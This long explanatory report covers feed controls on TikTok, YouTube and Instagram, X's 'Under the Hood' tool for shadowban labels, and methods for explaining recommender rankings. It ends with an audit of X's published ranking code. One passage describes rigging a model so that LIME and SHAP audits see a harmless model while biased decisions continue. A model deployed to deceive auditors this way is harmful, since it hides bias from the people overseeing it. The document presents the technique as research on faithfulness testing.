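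The training worked quickly. Each trained account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. Of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching their topic, 89 were on topic for cooking and for sports betting, and 76 for fitness. An untrained account got 17 cooking videos and 3 on each of the other two topics.

In a first trial, copies of a cooking account responded to cooking videos in three different ways over their next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked it "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. Watching cooking videos therefore causes the feed to show more of them, and the button reduces their share.

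The researchers then ran five longer experiments on each topic. In the second half of each, some copies stopped objecting and went back to watching. The researchers counted a relapse when such a copy got significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept objecting.

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
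| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "Not interested" button behaves like evidence about a person's tastes, which later evidence can outweigh, whereas a muted word stays muted until the person changes it. TikTok could fairly argue that someone who starts watching again has changed their mind, but a person trying to give up betting might call it a lapse and want the earlier instruction to stand. The button's label is consistent with either treatment, and users rarely learn which one they are getting. Only 9 per cent of the cues in Guo and Wei's catalogue stated how widely an action would apply or how long it would last.

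TikTok also puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many people will not find it. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their accounts, unlike real users, objected to every video on a topic and had no other interests.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly gave the same kind of negative feedback. Using the "Not interested" button removed 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, but barely affected the suggestions next to a video. In the study's survey of 300 American users, 44 per cent did not know that the button existed.

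Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the extension sent each click to YouTube as one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, did not send it. Compared with the control group, "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, a dislike 12 per cent, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, and "Don't recommend channel" 43 per cent.

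The gap between 88 and 11 per cent has several likely causes. Mozilla counted later videos that resembled the rejected one, while the other study counted a whole topic on one page. Mozilla's volunteers also had long histories and clicked only occasionally, so each click was a small part of the data YouTube had on them. Both results can be right, but the lower one is closer to what an ordinary user should expect. The lower result also explains why so many people believe the buttons do nothing.

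When Twitter published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that platforms should offer "more explicit and intuitive controls" than negative feedback. Some now do. In December 2025, Instagram began showing people an editable list of the short-video topics it infers they like. Threads, Meta's text-based app, followed in early 2026 with "Dear Algo", which lets a person write a public post asking for more or less of something and adjusts their feed for three days. Most controls lack information such as how long a change will last.

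An editable list of topics both explains a feed and lets people control it, and they can test it by deleting a topic and seeing what happens. But a separate program may have written the list as a summary that is only loosely connected to the numbers in the ranking model. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that when people request a feed in plain language, they recognise the result less easily the more wishes they combine. Users may therefore be unsure that the control worked even when it did.

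All of the commercial controls adjust the system's estimate of a person's tastes. Users can ask for less football, but not for a feed that gives less weight to whether they come back tomorrow. They have no setting for the company's objectives, apart from the option of a feed without profiling, which EU law requires the largest platforms to offer. Even when the controls work well, using them reveals very little about those objectives.

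### X's "Under the Hood"

X's newest tool is for people who post, many of whom suspect the platform of shadowbanning, or limiting who sees their posts without telling them. On 13 August 2026 X began a pilot of "Under the Hood", a settings page where users can download the labels X has attached to their account and posts over the past month. Social Media Today reported that X chose the first users at random from accounts at least a year old. X wanted people to be able to find out whether it was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair, and why they saw particular content.

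The first version was hard to use. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) reports that testers received a data file with monthly totals but no list of the posts concerned. One well-known user learned that two of his posts carried two different labels for adult content, and that X was hiding them from minors and from people who did not follow him. This information was precise and useful, but the file did not identify the two posts.

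X has since improved the tool. In September it expanded the report on possible restrictions, according to Hutchinson's *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026). The same update added notices about limits that X imposes because of local law, which Washenko described in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). On 30 October X began to list the individual restricted posts. By then the tool was open to free and paid accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

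X lists the posts that received a label only if they make up less than 5 per cent of the account's posts in the period, which removes much of the list's value. An account with ten posts can get a report, but it needs at least 21 before X will identify even one labelled post, because one post in 20 is exactly 5 per cent. A person with 200 posts, 10 of them labelled, also gets only a total. As a result, the people whom X restricts most heavily, who have the most reason to ask, learn the least about which posts led to the restrictions.

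X may have a sound reason for the limit. A spammer could publish a hundred variations of a message, see which ones got a label and work out how to avoid the label. Begeek notes that X already withholds some information to stop people from manipulating the algorithm. But the limit also applies to an artist whose drawings a classifier keeps mistaking for pornography.

The tool mainly helps with one of the four questions people may ask about a feed, which is what put a post in front of someone. It helps only from the author's side, by identifying labels that could keep a post from reaching people. A notice about local law also gives X's reason for a restriction. The tool does not show what the scoring formula rewards. One person's labels also cannot show whether the system is fair, because that would require comparing many accounts with similar posts.

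A report without labels does not prove that X isn't holding a post back. X can still cut an unlabeled post's score by a quarter for people who don't follow its author, show a similar post instead, or include the post in an experiment, which X's help page warns "may limit the reach of certain posts". Most often, though, an unlabeled post will have had little reach because the model predicted that few people would react to it.

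Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested that users give a chatbot their data file and the published code and ask what affects their posts. The chatbot could explain what a label means and which filter uses it. But the file contains labels and no predictions, so if a user asked why an unlabelled post reached few readers, the chatbot could only offer a plausible guess.

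## Computed explanations of the ranking model and whether they are faithful

A chatbot that had the predictions as well as the labels could do better than guess. For the scoring formula it could even be exact, because a weighted sum splits cleanly into parts. Each prediction's contribution to a post's score, compared with the average candidate, is

contribution = weight × (prediction − average prediction)

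The table applies this to the earlier posts A and B, with invented averages.

| Prediction | Weight | Average prediction | Contribution, A | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.03 | +0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | −0.0050 | +0.0050 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0002 | +0.0060 | 0 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00003 | +0.0023 | +0.0023 |
| **Total above average** | | | **+0.0133** | **+0.0173** |

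Likes are the main reason B scores higher than the average candidate, but they don't contribute to its lead over A. The report term raises both posts' scores, despite its negative weight, because this reader is less likely than usual to report them.

The result depends on the baseline. If the average like probability were 0.06, likes would count against both posts. If A were the baseline, the result would be the same as in the earlier direct comparison of the two posts.

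These contributions are also Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To calculate them, a program sets every prediction to its average, switches the predictions to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each prediction's change over all possible orders. In a weighted sum the order makes no difference, so switching B's reply prediction from its average of 0.005 to its real value of 0.006 always adds 0.005 to the score.

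This assumes that predictions not yet switched stay at their averages. A program could instead fill them in with the values that usually accompany the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which predicted reactions are not. Suppose predicted profile visits have a weight of zero but always rise and fall with predicted follows, and a high follow prediction adds 0.010 to a post's score. The first version credits all of it to follows, while the second credits 0.005 each to follows and profile visits, because either prediction reveals the other. A notice based on the second version could therefore name a reaction that has no effect on the score.

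### From the score to the prediction

The decomposition leaves out the discounts and reordering that follow the formula, and it does not explain the predictions themselves. Explaining why the model gave B a 0.6 per cent chance of a reply is much harder, because the inputs are the reader's past actions, perhaps hundreds of them, and a transformer does not add up a separate effect for each.

A toy model with two past actions shows the difficulty. Suppose a reader once replied to a match report and follows a football club. The model predicts a 6 per cent chance that the reader will reply to a new football post if their history contains either or both of these actions, and a 2 per cent chance if it contains neither.

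LIME, a method from 2016, approximates the model near a single case with a simpler formula. It makes many copies of the user's history, deletes random actions from each and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies close to the real history, and reports the actions with the largest weights.

The toy model has only four possible histories. If all four count equally, each action gets 2 percentage points in the fitted sum. If the real history counts fully, the histories with one action missing count half and the empty one counts a tenth, each action gets 0.8 points. Only the definition of "near" differs between the two cases. The first fitted sum also predicts 7 per cent for the real history, where the model gives 6.

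SHAP, which followed in 2017, estimates Shapley values for the inputs. Starting from an empty history, whichever of the two actions is added first raises the prediction by 4 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average, 2 points. Exact Shapley values always add up to the total change in the prediction, but the number of combinations doubles with every action, reaching about 10³⁰ for a history of 100 actions.

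Programs therefore simplify the calculation. For *Why This, Not That?* (2026), Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues ran experiments with films and other items, sorting each person's history into ten clusters before calculating Shapley values. Ten clusters have only 1,024 combinations, but the result can't show which item in a cluster mattered.

Mozolewski, Zych and colleagues, in *Explainable Next-Purchase Recommendations*, used SHAP to explain recommendations to people in terms of film genres. They matched their recommender's 19 unnamed factors one to one with 19 genres by strength of correlation, so every factor had to get a different genre, even if the fit was poor. The matching also ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative, so a factor could be named after a genre it counted against.

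Counterfactual methods look for a change that would alter the result. In the toy case, deleting either action alone leaves the prediction unchanged, but deleting both lowers it to 2 per cent. "Because you replied to a match report" therefore fails a deletion test, although LIME and SHAP both give that reply some credit. All three methods describe the model accurately, but they measure different things.

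### The smallest set of past actions

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2019) defines an explanation as the smallest set of a person's own actions whose removal would change the recommendation. *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems* (Ghazimatin, 2021) gives the example of someone whose top recommendation is a book about recovering from addiction. If this person had not liked two particular memoirs, a book on nutrition would have come first.

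The same search works for posts A and B, where B leads by 0.0040. Suppose the reader's history contains three relevant replies, and that deleting them would lower B's score by 0.0025, 0.0020 and 0.0010 without affecting A's. No single deletion is enough. Deleting the first two lowers B's score by 0.0045, which puts A ahead, and no other pair would work. The explanation is "If you had not written these two replies, A would have come first."

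For recommenders based on random walks through a network of people and items, PRINCE efficiently finds the smallest set of a user's past actions whose removal changes the recommendation. Most other models require an approximation. Varasteh and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate how much each past item helped keep one recommendation above another, then deleted items in order, starting with the highest estimate. In their example, an invented user sees *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart*, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reverses that ranking. *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars*, which a person might have guessed, scored much lower.

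Most histories need far more deletions. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Varasteh and colleagues found a reversal for 80 per cent of users of one recommender and 92 per cent of users of another. For these users, the program deleted an average of 24 and 21 films respectively. These averages may overstate how many deletions were needed, since the program deleted a tenth of the history at a time and the average user had rated about 95 films. Still, few people would read an explanation that names 20 films.

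The researchers suggest summaries such as "25 Marvel action films". Such a summary would need its own test, because deleting a different 25 Marvel films might not have the same effect. Very popular films also appeared often in the results. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15 per cent, the share of users with an explanation fell from 81 to 56 per cent on the first recommender. Most people would learn little about their own tastes from a condition such as "If you had not watched *Star Wars*", even if it is true.

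"Removing" an action can also mean two things. A program can delete the action from the input and leave the trained model alone, or it can delete it from the training data too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) proposes the second, using an approximation instead of fully retraining the model. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) sets a stricter standard by retraining the model without the action. On a feed like X's, which uses recent actions both as input and as training data, the two kinds of removal could give different answers. Neither recreates the posts the person would have seen and reacted to if the action had never happened.

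### Tests of faithfulness

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that assessed criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders in multiple cases. When the methods ranked the eleven most important words in news texts, most pairs had the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. Agreement was higher for images divided into large patches, where LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. None of these models was a recommender, but the long history of actions that a recommender takes as input is more like a text than a few image patches.

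Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method of this kind can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Models can also make the same predictions but have different explanations, a case that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies. For the earlier pair of platforms with identical feeds but different weights, an exact decomposition would correctly credit likes on one and replies on the other. A company can exploit disagreement between methods by trying several and publishing the most flattering result.

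A company can also rig a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this with a detector that sends real cases to a biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model. The explanation then lists harmless factors while decisions about real people stay biased. On a feed, a user history with half its actions missing at random could reveal that the model is being tested. *SHLIME* (2025) studies a defence, but an outsider would still need to confirm that the tested model is the one that produces the feed.

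Deletion tests check an explanation against the recommender by removing the past items that the explanation ranks as most important, then checking whether the recommender still suggests the same item. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on three recommenders. The table shows how often a MovieLens user's top recommendation stayed in the top five after these removals, so lower figures mean better explanations.

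| Recommender | Explanation method | 2 films deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Best method | 97.5% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | SHAP with clusters | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | Best method | 90.3% | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | SHAP with clusters | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Best method | 86.4% | 74.7% | 63.7% |
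| Neural collaborative filtering | SHAP with clusters | 97.9% | 95.5% | 93.0% |

Matrix factorisation multiplies two lists of numbers, much as X's search does, and the other two recommenders are neural networks. On all three, removing every film named in a short explanation usually left the recommendation in place. This can happen because the method picked the wrong films, or because the recommendation depends on so many films that no four of them matter much. The gap between the best method and SHAP on the same recommender shows that SHAP often picked badly. The clusters were probably part of the reason, because a faster version of SHAP that works without them left the item in place only 72.8 per cent of the time in the last case.

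The researchers' own method performed best. It compares the person's history with several other people's, produces an explanation from each comparison, and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. Selecting explanations this way gives the method an advantage in tests of faithfulness, although the measure does reflect how the recommender responds.

Longer counterfactual explanations succeed more often in changing the recommendation. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven counterfactual methods on six recommenders. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, one method deleted about one film and pushed the target film out of the top three 18 per cent of the time. Another deleted about 11 films and succeeded 81 per cent of the time. On a recommender that uses the whole network of users and films, a third method succeeded 98 per cent of the time,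 but it made more than 222,000 changes to the network, too many to be of much use as an explanation.

Speed is another limit. After separate training, some methods took a few milliseconds per explanation, but several network methods took minutes. All these tests used public datasets of ratings or purchases and recommenders that produce one score per item, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would perform on a feed with sixty predictions and several rounds of reordering.

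### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of deleted films or SHAP values into a readable sentence, but it can also write a convincing one without that input. *FIRE* (2025) criticises the common practice of training systems to explain recommendations by imitating customer reviews. Such a system learns what guests say about hotels they liked, which has little to do with why a recommender picked one. *FIRE* instead calculates SHAP values first and builds the text from them. The text will then repeat any errors in those values and may introduce new ones.

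A language model may not use the relevant information it is given. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the model that wrote the explanations did not use the user's history whenever the prompt also described the recommender, and neither did a larger model or a smaller one.

Some checks of faithfulness do not examine the recommender itself. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, combines expert ratings with an automatic check of the explanation's claims against recorded facts about the item. If a recommender picks a film because it is popular but the explanation attributes the choice to the film's director, the explanation passes the automatic check as long as the director's name is correct.

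Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, used a recommender whose calculation people can follow. It represents people through explicit user types and predicts scores on the same scale as real ratings. A language model turned the calculation into written explanations, and 326 people judged them on qualities such as transparency and trust. Those judgments don't test whether the explanations are faithful, but researchers could test that with this recommender by comparing each sentence with the calculation.

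Other recommenders are language models that write out their reasoning before they choose. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this written reasoning as a way to expose the model's mechanism. The reasoning still needs testing, for example by removing a step. If the model recommends the same list without the step "this person dislikes horror films", that step did not determine the result.

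### Reading the model's internal features

Attribution methods treat the model as a closed box and vary what goes in. According to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), they typically leave the meaning of its internal numbers unexplained. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover that meaning. It rewrites a person's list of numbers, *u*, as a sum of a few parts:

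u ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each *d* is a part, a list of numbers that is the same for everybody, and each *a* is the strength of that part in one person. Training penalises errors in rebuilding *u* and also the total of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. A shopper might be represented as 0.7 "dog lover" and 0.3 "new parent". A language model names each part afterwards by comparing the histories of people who score high and low on it.

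In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the method at Amazon on 100,000 invented shoppers, each a known mixture of some of 75 types. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types from the internal numbers of a transformer recommender. It was less accurate at estimating each shopper's mixture, with an average similarity to the true mixture of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and the best possible linear method would have reached 0.78.

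Real shoppers' true types are not known, so the researchers tested whether the named parts could find particular groups of people. They searched purchase records from about 5,000 Americans for new parents and people who had recently moved. The top results contained 5.3 times as many of these people as a random selection would. The internal numbers therefore contain information about private life, a risk that Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge. But the test does not show that a recommender uses this information to choose products.

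Research on language models gives another reason for caution: autoencoders with partly random components sometimes do as well as fully trained ones. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a partly random autoencoder on invented shoppers, and it matched the fully trained version only when the researchers had compressed the data heavily. They did not repeat the comparison on real shoppers.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) measures how well internal features match known attributes such as genre, which again shows only correlation. Changing a feature and observing the output is a stronger test. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) does this to control how much a recommender favours popular items. If turning a feature down leads the model to recommend fewer popular items, the feature influences the result, whether or not its label is right.

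### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and users don't know which cases those are. Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. On data with meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, a short list of rules can predict rearrest about as well as a secret commercial formula.

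In *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems*, Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues (2022) likewise write that a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "seems a myth". They also warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because its form is simple, and the widespread misreading of X's weighted sum supports their warning.

The usual reply is that recommendation differs from Rudin's examples. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* reports that early interpretable recommenders often predicted less well than unconstrained ones, and *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) notes that constraints added for interpretability can make recommendations less precise. A feed also has few ready-made variables like age, and instead has long lists of actions and millions of new posts. A rule such as "similar to posts you answered" doesn't remove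 the difficulty, because a model has to learn what "similar" means.

This reply is plausible for a feed the size of X's, but it needs to be tested. In a test by Mozolewski and colleagues on 100,000 film ratings, a factor model outscored a neural network on every measure of ranking quality and trained in 30 seconds instead of 286. The dataset was tiny, the researchers adjusted only one setting of each model, and the factors still needed names. Even so, the result shows that a more complex model does not always rank better. A platform could settle the question for its own feed by giving a random group of users an interpretable ranking model and publishing any loss in accuracy.

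It would also have to explain why that accuracy matters. A model that predicts angry replies slightly less well may not harm users. Rudin's argument is also weaker for a single football post than for a prison sentence because the stakes are lower, though a feed makes such choices for millions of people every day.

### Objectives and associations

Suppose a platform decides that replies lead to quarrels and changes their weight from 5 to −5. The ranking model still predicts a 0.6 per cent chance that the reader will reply to B, based on the same past behaviour. LIME and SHAP would explain this prediction as before, and a sparse autoencoder would find the same features, although the predicted chance of a reply now lowers B's score. These methods show which past behaviour the model associates with a reaction, but not whether the platform wants that reaction or what made the person react in the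 past.

The exact decomposition does show B's contribution from replies changing from +0.0050 to −0.0050, so anyone can see that the formula now penalises likely replies. It does not show why the company made the change. An interpretable ranking model would not reveal the reason either, because it explains only how a person's history leads to a prediction.

When counterfactual methods explain the final order, their answers depend on the weights as well as the predictions. With the weight at −5, A would rank above B, and deleting the reader's old replies would help B instead of hurting it. But a reader who sees only a list of old replies can't separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of the formula's weights.

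A platform could separate the two by rerunning a request with the reply weight set to zero and showing the reader which posts drop out of the feed. This would take little computation while the system still has the predictions, since it would only need to repeat the sum and the later steps. The methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared instead hold the recommender fixed and alter the record of what people did.

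## Publishing the code: what X's releases show and leave out

To rerun a feed with the reply weight set to zero, an outsider would need the code, the settings, the trained model and the data behind a real request. X has published more of this than any other very large platform, in stages, since 2023.

### Five releases in three years

Twitter first published its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk promised that anyone could use it to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics saw no sign that the code was fake, but described the release as "highly redacted" because it lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Musk also said that the live algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours, but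 the public copy received two substantial updates in the next two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025.

The 2025 update added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Much of the new material involved Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, which could now label posts for the filters and the ranking model to use.

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten system in a new repository (a project's folder of code and its history). Musk had promised to release all the code that recommends ordinary posts and advertisements, and to update it every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). Paul counted only about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines in the release (*X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*). The release left out the trained model and the program that fits advertisements into the feed. Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates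 social platforms to test other ways of ranking, told Engadget that nobody could reproduce X's recommendations without the model (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*).

X partly answered this complaint on 15 May. The documentation for xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) describes a single program that finds posts and ranks them, using a small trained model that anyone can download. Bessi thought this turned an "open source dump" into a "runnable system". The update also added the missing advertising program and Grox, the service that uses Grok to label posts. Glitchwire noted that X was still withholding the exact weights, various thresholds and some services.

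The release of 13 August supplied the weights, the training code and the rules of the visibility filters. Keith Coleman of X told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The code was now 10 to 15 times its previous size. Coleman also invited the public to submit improvements. Programmers can do that under the release's open licence, but they cannot test a change on X's users, so X would still decide what counts as an improvement.

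### Reading the code backwards from the feed

Bekavac and Mayer's code audit, from November 2026, is the most thorough examination of any of these releases. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one looked at news apps.

The audit covers the older repository, twitter/the-algorithm, as it stood after the September 2025 update. X's help pages still referred to that repository during the audit. The August 2026 release is in a different repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, so their findings don't automatically apply to the current feed.

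Because 615,000 lines are too many to read usefully from top to bottom, Bekavac and Mayer listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed. They traced each one backwards from the program that assembles the finished timeline, checking at every stage that the running system could reach it. They followed its inputs to the code that produced them, or as far as the released code allowed. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help find definitions and trace references, and checked every claim against the code themselves.

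They then sorted the components into four tiers, by how much an outsider can learn about each.

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in the live system | The discount for accounts the reader doesn't follow, with a default of 0.75 that X can override |
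| Interface only | A call to a system outside the release | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula shows what full inspection allows. It starts from a number *r*, calculated from the network of who follows whom, and converts it as follows:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r)

The program rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. An author with *r* = 0.001 gets 94, and one with *r* = 0.0001 gets 82. Outsiders can calculate exactly how *r* affects reputation, but they can't tell how reputation affects reach, because the score enters the 2025 feed only as an input to a ranking model that X did not release.

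Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the tiers with a paying user's reply that the system considers for someone who doesn't follow that user. The 48-hour age limit is fully inspectable. Settings outside the release determine which sources the system uses to search for the reply. An external model makes 15 predictions about the reply, and the formula multiplies them by unknown weights. The system then discounts the score twice, once because the reader doesn't follow the author and once because the post is a reply. With the default values, the score falls to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of what it was. If X has kept those defaults, an auditor can calculate the combined discount but not the score.

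### Thirteen dead ends

There are 13 dead ends in the audit, meaning points where code that the feed can reach depends on something X did not release.

| Component | What the release lacks | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Main ranking model | The model, its inputs and its learned parameters | Interface only |
| Alternative ranking model | The model and the definitions of its predictions | Interface only |
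| Scores for similar interests | The services that supply them | Interface only |
| Author reputation | The data and settings for the calculation | Parameter-dependent |
| Grok's labelling program | The prompts and the model | Interface only |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set, including political labels | Opaque |
| Grok's topic categories | The number that identifies each topic | Interface only |
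| Table of evergreen posts | The process that fills it | Opaque |
| Index of evergreen videos | The process that fills it | Interface only |
| Gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How X assigns them | Opaque |
| Video carousel in the feed | The entire product | Opaque |
| 30 ranking weights | The live values | Parameter-dependent |
| Switches for Grok, the alternative model, evergreen channels and logging | The live values | Parameter-dependent |

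X could resolve the last two by publishing lists of numbers. The other eleven need models, prompts, data or whole programs.

All 30 weights have a default of 0.0, so the scoring formula as published gives every post a score of zero. The code does limit the values X can set. The report weight must lie between −20,000 and 0, so a higher predicted chance of a report can never raise a score. Five weights for viewing time must lie between 0 and 1,000. But 22 others can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so their limits don't even show whether X rewards or penalises the predicted reaction.

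The check on what the running system can reach matters because X's repository still contains code that the feed no longer uses. The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around one main program but left in three older ones from 2023 that nothing calls. These older files refer to 36 parameters that are no longer defined anywhere, so they look exactly like dead ends. Among them are the 17 weights of the 2023 scoring formula and some filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who searched the code for suspicious words could have reported that X was hiding the settings of a filter against its rivals, even though the 2025 feed never runs that filter. Bekavac and Mayer admit that their own audit would have contained such mistakes without this check.

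The audit follows the connections in the published code, but X may connect the parts differently on its servers. It also can't establish which switches are on, how often a rule applies, or how the rule affects anyone's feed.

### Checkmarks, political labels and evergreen posts

Three parts of the code raised questions that the release could not answer. One question is whether paying for a checkmark increases an author's reach. The 2023 code openly multiplied the scores of paying authors. It also exempted their posts from a requirement that someone in the reader's network had liked the post or followed its author. Creators eligible to sell subscriptions received smaller multipliers of 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for everyone else. The 2025 feed uses none of these rules.

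Paid subscriptions could still affect ranking in several less direct ways, besides the checkmark's use as an input to the ranking model. The reputation calculation gives verified accounts the highest possible starting value. An older recommendation service, which X's push notification program still calls, puts paying authors' posts first by default. X also passes the reader's own subscription status to the system that chooses ranking settings, so it could rank posts differently for paying readers.

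Bekavac and Mayer suggest measuring the checkmark's effect by scoring matched posts with the checkmark input turned on and then off. If the predicted chance of a reply were 0.6 per cent with the checkmark and 0.5 per cent without it, the checkmark would raise the reply term by a fifth. This comparison would not explain why. Readers may reply more to authors with checkmarks, and the model may have learned the pattern from them. In that case, X would be responsible for supplying the input, but nobody at the company would have chosen the size of the boost.

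When the Grok layer is on, it attaches 13 annotations to each post, including a political label with values such as left, right and neutral. A programmer commented in the code that the label is "used only for metrics tracking". The rest of the release is consistent with that comment, since no filter, discount or model input uses the label.

X can, however, count how many posts of each kind it shows in a request and log the counts with the reader's user ID. The logging switch is off by default. If X turned it on, it would build up a record of the political mix each person sees. Programs outside the release could read that record, and the audit can't rule out that one of them uses it for advertising or to train another model. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the switch is on in X's live system and which programs read the logs.

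"Evergreen" content is material that X considers worth showing for longer than usual. The label gives a post extra ways of being found, but the main ranking system still drops every post older than 48 hours. The 2025 code has four channels for retrieving evergreen material, including one that works across national borders and one that searches for older videos from accounts the reader follows. All four are off by default, and the video channel seems to be a trial whose results the system discards. The video carousel, whose code X did not release, may follow different rules about age.

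The release doesn't show who or what puts a post on the evergreen list. If the channels are on, that choice could be editorial selection, in a system that X presents as driven by each reader's own history. It could also be trivial, for example if the list only collects posts that kept drawing likes after two days.

### What the August release settles

The August release includes the newer system's working weights, so outsiders can see which predicted reactions raise a score in that system and which lower it. This was one of the largest questions the audit left open. The release does not show what the weights were in 2025.

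The release also shows that someone studying the 2025 code could not tell which defaults were real. The discount for accounts the reader doesn't follow is 0.75 in the August code, the same as the 2025 default, but the weights of 0.0 were placeholders.

The August release still contains placeholders. *What's missing*, a list of the gaps in that release, reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the number 9.99. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as classifiers' scores usually do, a rule that acts above the cutoff would never act in a copy of the system run outside X. The list also gives as missing the prompts for Grox, some files of filter rules, the auction that selects advertisements, the store of who follows whom, and the code that builds a person's history of actions. The list is anonymous and deserves some caution, but it agrees with earlier complaints about the prompts and the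 model. Leibniz-HBI had also pointed out that X published the code of Grok-1 without the training data or the final model that X built into the feed.

The most important omission on the list is the live parameters of the ranking model. The small model released in May has two transformer layers and comes in a file of about three gigabytes. A researcher can use it to see how the system works and to confirm, for example, that candidates don't affect one another's predictions. That property comes from the design, so it should hold in a larger model with the same design. Tendencies learned in training may differ between the two models. If the small model gave angry posts higher reply predictions, the live model might do so more strongly, or hardly at all, because its size and training differ. A researcher who obtained the live model would still need the missing code that turns a person's history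 into its input.

Coleman's statement that people can run the ranker themselves is therefore true in a limited sense. They can run a ranker with X's design and weights, but they can't find out what X would have shown a particular person.

Grok's labels will be harder to make transparent than the weights. X's 2025 release did not define "slop", "spam" or "low quality", because the language model assigns those labels and the code receives only the result. The name of a label is weak evidence of its criteria. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a "safety blocklist" in Meta's personal agent, Muse, that included the websites of the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

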